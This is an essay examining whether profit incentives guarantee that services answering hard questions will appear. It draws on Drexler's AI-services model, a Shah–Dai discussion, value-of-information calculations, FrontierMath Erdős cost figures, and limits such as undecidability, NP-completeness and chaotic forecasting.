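# Do Economic Incentives Guarantee That Services Answering Hard Questions Get Built?

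## The claim that profit will supply the answers, and the objection to it

A question-answering service is a system or organisation that answers users' questions in return for a fee, a subscription or advertising revenue. Search engines, consultancies, medical laboratories and AI chatbots are examples. They mostly answer questions that somebody already knows how to settle. A hard question is one that neither the asker nor an ordinary expert can answer by looking it up or applying a routine procedure. It is much less clear when a working service will appear for hard questions.

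How disruptive a new technology will be is a hard question, and many people would pay for the answer. A pension fund would pay to know which industries the technology will ruin, and so would a ministry planning its retraining schemes. Students choosing a degree would pay too, and though each can't pay much, there are many of them. A correct and early answer could easily be worth more to all these buyers together than a large research team costs. Reports on the future of various technologies are already easy to buy, but buyers want correct reports, and the sale of reports doesn't show that correct ones are available.

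### The argument and its three versions

People who expect the answer to arrive tend to reason from the money. Set out in full, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The answer is worth more to the people who want it than it would cost to produce.
2. A provider could collect enough of that worth to cover the cost and keep a profit.
3. Where such a profit is on offer, some provider will go after it.
4. A provider who goes after it with enough money and effort will find the answer.
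5. So some provider will supply the answer.

Premise 2 concerns captured value, the part of an answer's worth that the provider can collect as revenue. This part can be small because a customer can share the answer with everyone else for free. Still, premises 1 to 3 are ordinary economics, and they are true in many markets.

Premise 4 is about what anyone can find out, while the other premises are about what people want and what they will do for money. People usually leave it out in conversation, I suspect because premise 1 makes it easy to miss.

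An answer can cost less than it is worth only if it has a cost, which means that somebody could write down a procedure for producing it and price that procedure. Where nobody has a procedure, there is no production cost to compare with the answer's value, so premise 1 assumes what is in dispute.

The claim that profit will supply the answers therefore comes in three versions, and people slide between them:

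- (a) If a service is feasible and profitable, someone will supply it.
- (b) If a service is not yet feasible, the expected profit will make it feasible.
- (c) The expected profit will make it feasible by the time people need the answer.

The objection is that no reward can produce an answer that providers cannot find with the available methods, meaning the techniques, data, instruments and computing power they have at the time. A question is intractable for these methods if providers cannot answer it with them at any budget they could raise, though a later method may change this.

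A shipowner in 1700 would have paid handsomely for a reliable forecast of next week's storms, as would every other shipowner in the port, because they all had cargo at stake. Nobody could sell them one, because there were no networks of weather stations, no telegraph to gather the readings and no machines to do the calculations. Useful forecasts eventually became available, but long after these shipowners had died.

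That story does not count against version (a), which does not apply to the forecast because the forecast was not feasible. Version (a) can fail for other reasons, such as answers leaking to people who haven't paid. Version (c) plainly failed in the shipowner's case. It is harder to say whether (b) failed too. Forecasting did become feasible, but one would have to know how much of the credit belongs to people hoping to profit from it and how much to people building telegraphs and computers for other purposes.

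Solvability, written *q*, is the probability that the available methods can answer the question. The success rate per attempt, written *r*, is the probability that one attempt succeeds, given that the question is solvable by the method. Money buys more attempts, which raise a provider's chance of success towards *q* but never past it. If *q* is 0.1, a provider with an unlimited budget for attempts still has a nine in ten chance of failing. Only a new method can raise *q*, and version (b) amounts to the prediction that profit will pay for one.

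That prediction has serious defenders. Demand-pull is the view that expected profit determines which inventions people make. Its supporters can answer the objection by saying that methods are products too, and that people develop them when doing so is profitable. This reply is good as far as it goes, and it makes (b) a claim about the history of invention, which one can check. But a guarantee requires more than a tendency. If profit leads people to develop some missing methods but not others, a buyer waiting for a particular answer still has to find out whether the method for it will be developed.

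### Services that build services

AI makes version (b) look more plausible because it suggests a general way to produce new services on request. Drexler (2019) described one in detail in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. He proposed picturing advanced AI as a growing collection of services, meaning tasks performed to serve a client, instead of the usual picture of one powerful agent with its own goals. His standard example is translation. A system might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering to translate superbly, but its job would still be only to translate the text and then stop.

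On this model, the collection is general because one of its services develops new services. Drexler broke that work into parts that software could take over bit by bit: interpreting what a person is asking for, suggesting ways to build it, developing and testing the system, monitoring it in use, and upgrading it. A client with a new need would go to the service that builds services. Drexler wrote of new services appearing "in response to human demand", which is about as close as he comes in the report to claiming that demand will supply the answers.

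He argues that the range of services will keep widening. If advances in AI gradually allow people to automate all human tasks, those tasks will include the parts of AI research that people still do. Automating those parts will speed up further advances.

This works well for tasks that people can already do. It works less well for the disruption question, because no analyst now forecasts disruption correctly, and automating the analysts would produce the existing forecasts faster and more cheaply. Drexler expected services to go well beyond human performance, so he would not accept human ability as a ceiling. But the claim that they can exceed it on a question with little evidence needs a separate argument, and his remarks on learning suggest that he saw the difficulty. He wrote that a fully general learning algorithm would enable a system to learn any particular competence but would not ensure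 that it did, because time, information and resources are limited. He also expected that people would have to supply the fundamental innovations and define the space for automated search "for some time to come". The limit on information bears on (b), and the dependence on human insight bears on (c).

### The exchange between Shah and Dai

The disruption question comes from a discussion of Drexler's model. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarized Drexler's report in a post, Shah (2019), *Reframing Superintelligence*, which defines a service as an AI system that performs a particular task within fixed limits on its output, resources and time. In the comments, Wei Dai, who had written several essays on AI safety, complained that Drexler had given three short paragraphs out of hundreds of pages to what Dai called human safety problems, the ways in which people's own values and judgement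 may fail them. Dai thought that AI would make these problems worse by default.

Shah was more hopeful. A world of AI services would already need services for testing, for monitoring and for checking whether people would approve of a given objective. It seemed "fairly easy" to him to add others that assess how disruptive new technologies will be, how underdetermined human values are, whether a plan closes off later options, and what blind spots people have.

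Dai asked how anyone would implement such services, using as his example one that warns of disruption from new technologies. He argued that developers could not simply apply machine learning, because there is little training data and lessons from past technologies may not apply to new ones in new social conditions. A system built on any narrow technique could easily miss the novel consequences and answer wrongly. Developers could perhaps build the service on a general-purpose reasoner instead, but by the time one existed, AI would already have produced many new technologies that are risky for people to face, so the warning would come too late.

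The point about data is an objection to version (b), and the point about the general reasoner is an objection to (c). Together they leave room for the service only if some technique can foresee novel consequences and is available before AI of similar ability has caused them. Dai did not prove that there is no such technique, but he showed that anyone who expects the service should explain what it would be.

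When asked whether he could explain how to implement the services, Shah replied "Not really." He was taking what forecasters call an outside view, predicting from how similar things have gone before without a model of the mechanism. He reasoned that AI has been managing more and more complex tasks and people generally find ways to do things, so the range of tasks AI can do will probably keep growing. He agreed with the rest of Dai's comment, which he read as showing that a few possible mechanisms don't work.

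Shah argued from a trend. He did not say that somebody would build a disruption-assessing service because customers would pay for it, so it would be unfair to attribute the economic claim to him. But both arguments have the same weakness, which is that people take a reason to expect more services in general as a reason to expect a particular one.

Shah's forecast has held up well for AI as a whole. Systems now do far more than they did in 2019, though with fewer and more general models than Drexler had pictured. But progress in AI as a whole doesn't guarantee progress on a particular service. Elsewhere in the thread, Shah suggested that AI services might make up for weak explicit reasoning by learning from good simulators, gathering far more data than any person could, or coming from a process that tries many designs and keeps the one that performs best. He also said he found Drexler's picture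 most convincing on the assumption that a system needs experience in a domain to become competent in it. Such experience is hard to get for forecasting disruption. Nobody has a trustworthy simulator of a society absorbing an unfamiliar technology, there is only one history to gather data from, and it may take a decade to find out which design forecast best.

Shah also described the problem in terms of iterated amplification, a proposal for training AI by breaking problems down. A hard question becomes a tree of easier questions, and the basic system can already answer the ones at the bottom. Dai found this sensible and restated his worry in the same terms. The services that matter most for safety might be high in the tree, or outside it altogether, while the easier and more dangerous services lower down arrive first and are hard to keep from people. Shah said this seemed right. By the end,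 the two mostly agreed that steady progress in general does not determine when a given service arrives, or whether it does.

### Ability and incentive

*Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a 2019 talk by the research organisation Ought, most clearly separates the two things that premise 4 runs together. Ought, which studied how to hand difficult thinking over to machines, said that the way to get any problem solved is to find experts, human or machine, who can solve it in principle, and then give them robust incentives to solve it for you. It immediately added that both steps are incredibly difficult, and spent the rest of the talk on incentives.

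The talk's main example shows why that was a reasonable choice. A patient is deciding whether to have laser eye surgery or keep wearing glasses. Doctors know the risks, former patients know what it was like, and other relevant facts are scattered across the internet. These people are able to help him, but he has no reason to trust that they are working for him, so Ought asked him to imagine experts who care only about the score or payment he gives their answers. Under that assumption, the quality of the answers depends almost entirely on how the reward is designed.

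For the disruption question, by contrast, rewarding good answers is easier than producing them. A funder can pay only the forecasters who turn out to be right and still end up rewarding nothing but luck. Ought also mentioned donors to cancer research, who want scientists to rule out dead ends quickly, while the scientists have papers to publish and careers to advance. Better incentives would probably get dead ends reported sooner, which would be useful but would not in itself provide a cure.

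Money has some effect on ability because it pays for experts' training and equipment, so version (b) deserves a proper examination. A large reward is evidence that many people will attempt the recipe's incentive step. But the economic argument also has to show that someone can complete the ability step, and the size of the reward is weak evidence of that, since a question can stay valuable for a long time because nobody has managed to answer it.

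Even when able experts exist, incentives reward good answers only if buyers can recognise them. Verification means checking whether an answer is right, by proof, test, later outcome or expert review. Ought distinguished closed tasks, such as winning a game of Go, from open-ended ones, such as designing a great board game. Anyone can count the territory at the end of a Go game, but designing a great game includes working out what counts as success. Ought proposed judging answers to open-ended tasks through a series of easier subquestions. Where no check works, the answer is a credence good, the economists' term for a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it, and a provider can earn a living from wrong answers.

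### Four checks

One can judge whether a given answering service will exist by examining what supports each premise in that service's case.

1. Value. What is a right answer worth, what would it cost to look for, and how much of the worth could a provider collect? If the captured value is too small, a perfectly feasible service may never appear.
2. Method. Can any available method answer the question? If one can, and the value is there, version (a) applies and the optimist is probably right.
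3. The power of money to create a method. If no available method will do, is there good reason to think that funding would produce one, and before the answer loses its use? This is where (b) and (c) have to earn their place, case by case.
4. Verification. Could buyers tell a right answer from a wrong one, and soon enough to matter? If they could not, a service may well appear, find customers and prosper without ever answering the question.

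## What an answer is worth, what it costs, and what the provider can collect

An answering service passes the first check when the money its provider could collect, times the chance of success, exceeds the cost of trying. The chance of success is usually the hardest of the three to estimate, because it includes the solvability *q*.

### The value of information

The value of information is the expected gain from making a decision with the answer rather than without it. For example, a manufacturer is deciding whether to build a factory for a product that a new technology may make obsolete. The factory will earn $10 million if the product survives and lose $8 million if it doesn't. The manufacturer thinks the product has a 60% chance of surviving.

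Without further information, building has an expected profit of 0.6 × $10 million − 0.4 × $8 million, or $2.8 million, so the manufacturer builds. If it could learn beforehand whether the product would survive, it would build only when the answer was yes, for an expected profit of 0.6 × $10 million, or $6 million. The answer is therefore worth $3.2 million to this manufacturer, which is the most it should pay.

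Real forecasters make mistakes. Suppose one is right 80% of the time, whichever way things turn out. The manufacturer builds when he predicts survival and stays out when he predicts obsolescence, so its expected profit is 0.48 × $10 million − 0.08 × $8 million, or $4.16 million. His forecast is worth $1.36 million, less than half the value of a perfect forecast. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time is worth nothing to this manufacturer. It would still expect to profit from building after he predicted obsolescence, so it would build whatever he said. In this example, a forecaster must be right more than about 65% of the time for his forecast to be worth anything.

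That threshold depends on the buyer. A manufacturer that stood to lose $15 million instead of $8 million would be indifferent between building and not building, so any forecaster better than a coin toss would help it. When someone says an answer is worth billions, then, it matters whether they mean the true answer or one that a provider could plausibly deliver. Timing also matters, because a forecast that arrives after the manufacturer has built the factory can't save it the $8 million.

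### How much of the value a provider can collect

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer cannot tell what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and once he has it he no longer needs to pay. Chicago Booth's *How Many Questions Can the World Afford to Ask AI?* reports that Alec Litowitz, Nicholas Polson and Vadim Sokolov apply this paradox to AI queries and conclude that nobody can price them efficiently.

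People still sell information, and the factory example suggests how. The manufacturer could work out a fair price before hearing the forecast because it knew which decision the forecast might change. It only needed to trust the forecaster's accuracy, which it could judge from his past record if he had one. Arrow's paradox is a bigger obstacle when the buyer can't list the possible answers in advance. For example, a company can hardly price a warning about a danger it has never thought of.

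Copying is a separate problem. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) starts from the textbook point that competition pushes a product's price down towards the cost of making one more unit. Another copy of an answer costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price almost to zero, and the person who paid for the research gets no return. Producers avoid this by restricting who can use the information, through patents, copyright, secrecy or market power. Governments sometimes pay for the research instead.

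Suppose fifty manufacturers face the same decision about a factory, and one firm's choice doesn't affect another's profits. The answer is worth $3.2 million to each firm, or $160 million in total. If the provider sells it to one firm and it leaks to the other forty-nine, the provider collects at most $3.2 million, or 2% of that total.

The best-known estimate for innovation in general is about the same. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept roughly 2% of the gains from their innovations in the decades after the Second World War, while consumers got most of the rest. That is an average over very different industries, so it is weak evidence about any particular answering service. A small share can still be enough, since $3.2 million would pay for a good deal of research. But multiplying the number of people who want an answer by what it is worth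 to each of them gives a figure far above the provider's likely revenue.

A provider could also keep the answer private and use it. Someone who knew which industries a new technology was about to ruin could bet against their shares, and might well make more that way than by publishing a report. Vincent and colleagues expect AI to make this more common, because it makes public information easier to exploit and so leaves the largest profits to firms with the capital and secrecy to use information themselves. They argue for collective bargaining by the producers of information, and their forecasts about concentrated power are speculative. Still, the possibility leaves a gap in the argument from profit, because finding an answer can be very profitable even if the public never gets a service from it.

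Many answers benefit everyone, including people who did nothing to obtain them, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. Gans (2024), in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?*, modelled this behaviour on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions without pay. By 2022 the site held tens of millions of questions and answers.

In the model, contributors compare the effort of answering a question with the reputation they would gain and the benefit of having the answer available. If someone else answers, they still get that second benefit, only a little later, so they have a reason to wait. Only those who find the question easy answer it.

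Gans then added an AI that answers the easy questions immediately and for free. The remaining questions are harder, so a contributor can rely less on someone else to answer them and becomes more willing to do it himself. Humans and AI together answer more questions than humans did alone. Gans offers this result against the fear that chatbots will cut off their own supply of training data by drawing people away from the sites they learned from.

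Gans reached a less encouraging result when he let the AI company in his model pay contributors. A higher fee gives each contributor more reason to answer, but also more reason to wait, because the others are more likely to answer too. So the company gets less for its money than one would expect, and it doesn't buy some answers that are worth more than they cost. Gans had assumed that the company could check every answer perfectly, for instance by running the code, and that somebody on the site could answer each question at some finite cost. Services can therefore fail to appear even when people could supply the answers and the company could easily check them.

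### When another attempt is worth paying for

Now suppose that the provider has estimated its captured value, and call it *W*. Each attempt costs *c*. If the question is solvable, an attempt succeeds with probability *r*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *r*)^*k*. The question is solvable with probability *q*, so the chance of getting an answer within *k* attempts is

*q*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*k*]

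The part in square brackets never exceeds 1, which is why extra attempts can't lift the chance above *q*.

The first attempt succeeds with probability *qr*, so it is worth making if *qrW*, the expected captured value, is at least the cost *c*. If *q* is 0.1, *r* is 0.2 and the attempt costs $300, it has a 2% chance of success, and the provider must capture at least $300 ÷ 0.02, or $15,000, from a success.

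If the attempt fails, the provider has learned something. Failures are more likely when a question is unsolvable, so each one should lower its estimate of *q*. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the question is solvable after *k* failures is

*q*(1 − *r*)^*k* ÷ [1 − *q* + *q*(1 − *r*)^*k*]

The next attempt is worth making only if *W* is at least *c* divided by *r* times this new probability.

| Failures so far | Chance that this many attempts would have found the answer | Probability that the question is solvable, given the failures | Captured value needed to justify the next attempt |
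|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | $15,000 |
| 5 | 6.7% | 3.5% | about $43,000 |
| 10 | 8.9% | 1.2% | about $127,000 |
| 20 | 9.9% | 0.13% | about $1.2 million |

Each attempt costs the same, but the required value rises because each failure makes the provider less confident that the question is solvable. If the provider were certain it was solvable, the required value would be $1,500 before every attempt, and repeated failures would never be a reason to give up.

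A provider that could collect $50,000 for an answer should stop after six failed attempts, because the value required to justify another attempt would then exceed $50,000. Its expected revenue is about $3,700 and its expected spending about $1,700, but it has a 93% chance of ending up without an answer. An investor funding a hundred unrelated questions of this kind can expect about seven answers and a healthy profit. A customer waiting for one particular answer will probably not get it, even though the provider makes no mistake by stopping.

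The formula favors the provider in one respect, because it assumes that the attempts are independent. A team that reruns the same program on the same data may repeat its earlier failure, and then the extra attempts help even less than the table implies.

### The FrontierMath Erdős results

Real figures of this kind are rare, because people who announce their successes seldom count their failures. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set out to count both in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Tom Adamczewski works at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. Thomas Bloom is a mathematician who runs a website that collects the many hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 problems still open in August 2026, Bloom picked the 68 he thought most interesting and difficult.

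The AI models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, for $218 and $247. The other four models solved none.

Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000, which is $300 divided by the success rate of about 3% (two out of 68). They add that this may be a modest price for settling an important open problem. The true cost was higher, because Epoch AI did not yet know the new model's prices and metered the spending at an older model's rates. The attempts that ran out of money actually cost $545 to $572 each. On those figures, the run cost about $37,000, or more than $18,000 for each of the two solutions. The $10,000 estimate is still fair for a $300 limit,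 because attempts that failed on the larger budget would also have failed on the smaller one.

The team made further attempts with the same model, using larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, the model solved five of the 68 problems at a computing cost of over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solution.

The results for individual problems don't support treating that $44,000 as a price at which anyone could buy a theorem. The model solved one problem in all six attempts, at $47 to $271 per attempt, and another in all four. It solved a third in two of four attempts, and each of the last two in one of three. The team attempted 56 of the other 63 problems two to five times each, and all 172 attempts failed.

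The fourteen successful attempts cost less than $4,600, about 2% of the total, and nearly all the rest went on failures. So the average mixes a few problems that this model could solve quite cheaply with many that it couldn't solve for any amount the team spent. The average depends mostly on how many unsolved problems were in the set. If Bloom had picked another hundred problems on which the model always failed, the cost per solution would have risen sharply, even though the five solutions would have cost the same.

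Three failures on an unsolved problem make it very unlikely that the model could solve it nearly every time. They don't rule out a success rate of one in three, because at that rate three failures in a row would happen about 30% of the time. Adamczewski and Bloom are right that spending more led to more solutions, since four of the successful attempts cost over $300. But those attempts are evidence about the problems the model solved, and a funder can't use them to work out how much of the next $220,000 would go on problems it can't solve.

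Some failures may also have had little to do with mathematics, because a model can find a good argument and then reach its spending limit while writing it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean.

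Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, listed solutions to 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of these came from a single release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI that month. So at least twelve problems that remained unsolved after the first $220,000 was spent were solved within about two months. Anyone who had concluded in September that AI would not solve them for years was wrong. But a funder who had only declined to pay for another run of the same model may well have been right, because *q* describes the methods available at a given time, and OpenAI may have used better ones. Once better methods are available, a provider should re-estimate *q* and may have good reason to start again.

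These problems also suit an answering service unusually well, because a computer can check the answers. Making money from the answers would be harder, because anyone can read a published proof for free. It is hard to see who would pay $44,000 for one, except a funder offering a prize or a company that wanted the publicity.

### How value and cost change with distance from what is known

Bloom's problems were all hard, but hard questions differ in how far they are from what people already understand. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2025) presents a model in which a question's novelty determines both the value of its answer and the difficulty of finding it.

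Carnehl and Schneider place questions along a line. The answers follow a Brownian motion, a continuous random walk, so neighbouring questions have similar answers. Someone who knows one answer can guess at the answers nearby, and the variance of the guess, a measure of its uncertainty, grows in proportion to the distance. People act on a guess only if its variance is below some tolerance, *T*. (Carnehl and Schneider call this *q*, but it is unrelated to solvability.) Acting on a guess with variance *v* has an expected payoff of 1 − *v*/*T*, and doing nothing has a payoff of zero. The value of a discovery is the total improvement it makes to these decisions, which is the value of information again, added up over many questions.

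In a 2022 draft of the paper, Carnehl and Schneider derived the value of a discovery at a distance *d* beyond the last known answer as *d* − *d*²/(6*T*), for distances up to 4*T*. A discovery very close to what people know is worth little, because they could nearly have guessed it. The value peaks at 1.5*T* when the distance is 3*T*. At greater distances it declines towards *T*, because an isolated answer helps only with the questions right around it.

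For a given chance of success, the cost of searching beyond the frontier rises in proportion to the distance, so researchers prefer to choose questions closer than the peak, at a distance between 2*T* and 3*T*. In the final version, Carnehl and Schneider conclude that researchers choose overly narrow questions and fail too often.

In the model in Carnehl and Schneider's draft, one failure is enough to stop progress for good. Researchers look where the answer is most likely to be. If it lies somewhere unlikely, they miss it, and their successors, who know only what they knew, look in the same place and miss it too. This result depends on assuming that researchers are all alike and learn nothing from other people's failures, and both assumptions are too strong. But it is still a good reason to question whether attempts are independent, because a hundred teams trained in the same way may amount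 to far fewer than a hundred separate tries.

The draft illustrates the model with proteins. Biologists had put more than 150,000 measured protein structures in a public database. Because proteins with similar sequences tend to have similar structures, each measurement helps researchers predict the structures of related proteins. The people who measured the structures gave away most of the value of their work, as does anyone whose answer makes later questions easier.

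The same is true of what Carnehl and Schneider call moonshots, discoveries far from existing knowledge. A moonshot is worth less at first than a nearer discovery, but it guides later researchers, who fill the gap. A patient funder may therefore want to pay for one when the cost of research is neither very low nor very high. A commercial provider usually can't charge the researchers who come later. Gans (2026) narrows this case for moonshots in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge*, which shows that in a two-period version of the model where research costs nothing, an ideal planner would never push the frontier outwards and then go back to fill the new gap.

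*Genius on Demand* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) uses a simplified form of this model to examine what happens when AI makes brilliant researchers plentiful. Routine workers extrapolate from a known answer and decline to answer when the uncertainty is too great, while geniuses can work out an exact answer to any question. An answer is worth 1, and a genius's cost is *η* (eta) times the square of the distance from the known answer. AI geniuses have the same ability at an equal or higher cost and are unlimited in number.

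When geniuses are scarce, a manager should often assign them to questions at the edge of what routine workers can handle, where they add the most. Once AI geniuses become abundant, they take over the questions at middle distances, human geniuses move to the most remote ones, and questions that nobody used to answer get answered. If AI is efficient enough, the routine workers lose their jobs.

Agrawal and colleagues assume most of what optimists about answering services would want to establish with that last result. Their geniuses can answer any question, and they restrict the costs so that answering is worthwhile over the whole range. For a question at the far edge, at a distance of 0.5, with *η* equal to 2, the genius's cost is 0.5 and the answer brings a net gain of 0.5. If even a genius had only a one in ten chance of finding the answer, the expected value would fall to 0.1 while the cost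 stayed at 0.5, so the manager should leave the question alone, however many geniuses were available. Agrawal and colleagues were studying how to allocate people who can answer questions, so they had no need to ask whether such people exist, and their paper can't be used to show that they do.

Carnehl and Schneider make a milder form of the same assumption. Every question in their model has an answer, and a researcher can get as close as she likes to certain success by paying for a wider search. They say they have a single mature field in mind, where the assumption is fairly reasonable. It is much less reasonable for a question such as how disruptive a new technology will be, where nobody knows how wide the search would have to be or whether searching harder would help.

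Access to AI may also change which questions people ask. In *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025), scientists with a moderately capable AI "work to the AI", keeping to questions it can help with. Only a much more capable AI always leads them to pursue more novel questions. So the trade in answers could grow while interest in the hardest questions falls.

### AI providers' revenue and costs

AI companies already sell answers in enormous numbers, and the cost of producing one has fallen sharply. Chicago Booth reports that the cost of a million tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process, fell from $60 in late 2021 to 6 cents in late 2024. At 6 cents per million, an explanation of about 1,000 tokens on how a vaccine works costs less than a hundredth of a cent. One $300 attempt at an Erdős problem costs as much as five million such explanations.

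Cheaper tokens do not mean that providers' revenue covers their costs. A company may profit on every query and still lose money overall, because it also has to pay for training models and building data centres. Demand has grown as prices have fallen, so total spending on computing can rise while each answer gets cheaper. Even a company that covered all its costs might be making its money entirely from easy questions, so its profits would not be evidence that answering hard ones is profitable.

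There is some reason to expect that pattern. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov argue that the most profitable uses of AI tend to take priority over socially valuable ones, contrasting advertising copy with research on rare diseases. How a company charges matters too. Someone on a flat monthly subscription pays the same whether or not the chatbot answers her one hard question that month, and she will probably renew if it handled her other forty well.

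## Whether any available method can answer the question

No matter how much people would pay for an answer, a provider needs a way to find it. It may not have one, for example because no general procedure exists, the search is too large, the outcome depends on details that nobody can measure, the data doesn't exist yet, or nobody has had the right idea.

If no procedure can answer a question, funding will not produce one. When the obstacle is a huge search or an unmeasurable detail, money helps a little, but each small gain costs as much as all the earlier ones combined. Funding is more promising when data or ideas are missing, because it sometimes removes those obstacles completely. A funder told that a question is "too hard" should therefore find out why before deciding whether to pay.

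### No general procedure exists

The best-known example is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether any given computer program will stop or run forever on a given input. Software companies would pay for a service that could always tell, but in 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case.

Suppose a program H could always correctly determine whether a given program stops on a given input. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. If H answers that it would stop, D runs forever, and if H answers that it would run forever, D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of what H answers, so H is wrong about D. Such a D can be written for any H, so no H is always correct.

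*Computing Equilibria* (Roughgarden, 2009), a survey of hard problems in game theory, mentions a counting argument showing that many other problems have no algorithm either. Every program is a finite text, so one could list all programs, but even an infinite list could not include every problem. Hardly anyone would want most of the problems without algorithms solved, so the argument is weak evidence about how often customers will encounter one.

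If a provider promises to answer every question about arbitrary programs, or about any system flexible enough to imitate them, more money won't help it keep that promise. It can still sell a tool that answers for many programs and returns "don't know" for the rest. This obstacle is called undecidability, and it applies only to infinite families of questions. For a single yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" is correct, and the difficulty is knowing which. So undecidability can't explain why nobody has forecast the effects of one particular technology.

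### The search grows too fast

Answering many questions requires finding a combination that works. With *n* yes-or-no choices, there are 2^*n* combinations. The table is based on a hypothetical machine that checks 10^18 (a billion billion) of them every second.

| Yes-or-no choices | Time to check every combination |
|---|---|
| 60 | about 1 second |
| 80 | about 14 days |
| 100 | about 40,000 years |
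| 120 | about 42 billion years |

Each additional choice doubles the time, so a provider that doubles its budget can handle one more choice. Multiplying the budget by a thousand adds only about ten choices.

A huge number of combinations doesn't by itself make a question intractable. Roughgarden gives the example of matching 1,000 new doctors to 1,000 hospitals so that no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the partners they got. There are more possible matchings than atoms in the known universe, but a method analysed by David Gale and Lloyd Shapley easily finds one that meets this condition. Each doctor applies to her favourite hospital. Each hospital provisionally keeps the best applicant so far and rejects the others, who apply to their next choices. The process ends after at most a million applications.

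Roughgarden's other example is choosing a committee of 15 from 150 employees, many of whom can't stand each other, so that all 15 get along. The machine above could check all of the roughly 10^20 possible committees in under three minutes. But it would need about five million billion years to check every committee of 30 from 300 employees, and nobody knows a shortcut that works for every office.

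Computer scientists doubt that any fast method can solve the committee problem, because it is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. People have looked for such a method for decades without finding one, though nobody has proved that none exists.

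A question probably has no fast method available if someone has shown that such a method would also solve a problem known to be NP-complete. Faster machines are then a poor investment. If each added choice doubles the running time, doubling the computing power lets a provider handle only one more choice. A better algorithm, if one exists, is worth far more. If its running time grows with the square of the problem's size, the same doubling lets the provider handle problems 41% larger.

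### The outcome depends on details nobody can measure

Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every *d* days. If the error starts at *e* and the forecast becomes useless when it reaches *E*, the forecast lasts for

*d* × log₂(*E*/*e*) days

If a forecast's error doubles every two days and starts at 1/64 of the tolerable error, the forecast stays within tolerance for 12 days. Halving the starting error adds two days. Doubling the forecast's range to 24 days would require measurements 64 times as accurate.

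The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, whereas this formula would let a sufficiently rich weather service extend its forecasts forever, two days at a time. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so errors in the small eddies grow faster, and they then spread to the larger patterns. Measuring finer details therefore extends the forecast by less and less. In the standard theory of turbulence, an eddy half the size changes in about 63% of the time. If removing the errors at one scale adds a day to the forecast, removing them at half that scale adds 0.63 days, then 0.4 days, and so on. The infinite series adds up to only 2.7 days.

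In Lorenz's model, the largest weather patterns could be predicted at most a few weeks ahead. That figure depends on his assumptions about how energy is spread across eddies of different sizes, so it is only an estimate. Forecasters haven't reached this limit yet, and in recent decades they have extended useful forecasts by roughly one day per decade.

One can recognise this obstacle by running a model twice from almost identical starting points and seeing how soon the runs diverge. A different question may still be answerable. Nobody can predict whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but an insurer who only needs the usual number of rainy days can look that up.

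### The data do not exist yet

In a comment on *Reframing Superintelligence*, Donald Hobson wrote that AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, would play perfect chess the first time it learned the rules. The rules contain all the information needed to play perfectly, so the only obstacle is searching through the possible moves. But a drug company couldn't use AIXI to find out whether a new compound will damage people's livers after twenty years of use, unless the answer followed from existing measurements.

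*Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018) draws a similar line between information a buyer can't access and information that is too laborious to extract. Its example of the second is Volkswagen, which built diesel engines that ran cleanly during official emissions tests but not on the road. Regulators had the cars and could have caught the deception by testing them differently, but they couldn't test every possible driving condition.

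A funder can often buy data by paying for a survey, a telescope or a clinical trial, and a larger budget usually buys a better one. But if a question depends on what happens over twenty years, a larger budget can't shorten the wait. Dai objects that past technologies give a service that forecasts disruption too few examples, and perhaps the wrong ones. Money couldn't fully solve this problem. A funder could pay historians to document old technologies more thoroughly, which might help, but it couldn't buy observations of a new technology's effects before they happen.

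### The idea is missing

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, estimated that the Sun had probably not been shining for more than 100 million years. He knew how much energy it gave off, and the largest source he could think of was the Sun's gravity, which would release heat as the Sun shrank. The Sun is about 4.6 billion years old. Better measurements of sunlight wouldn't have corrected his estimate, because nuclear fusion powers the Sun and nobody had yet discovered the atomic nucleus.

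The lack of a workable method is the hardest obstacle to recognise in advance. One sign is that experts can't say which observation or calculation would settle the question. Another is that their answers stop improving however much they spend. Kelvin would have seen neither sign, because he had a calculation that gave an answer, though he did allow for an unknown source of energy. Funders can pay people to look for a missing idea, but those people can't promise when they will find it.

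### Can a market find what no computer can?

Someone who expects profit to supply the answers might object that markets set prices for millions of goods without anybody solving the equations, so they may also find answers that no single provider could compute. Theoretical computer scientists draw on the study of equilibria to reply to this objection.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player in a game, where no player could do better by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to pick each move with equal probability. In 1950 John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, and economists have used the idea ever since to predict behaviour. But his proof doesn't provide a fast way to find one.

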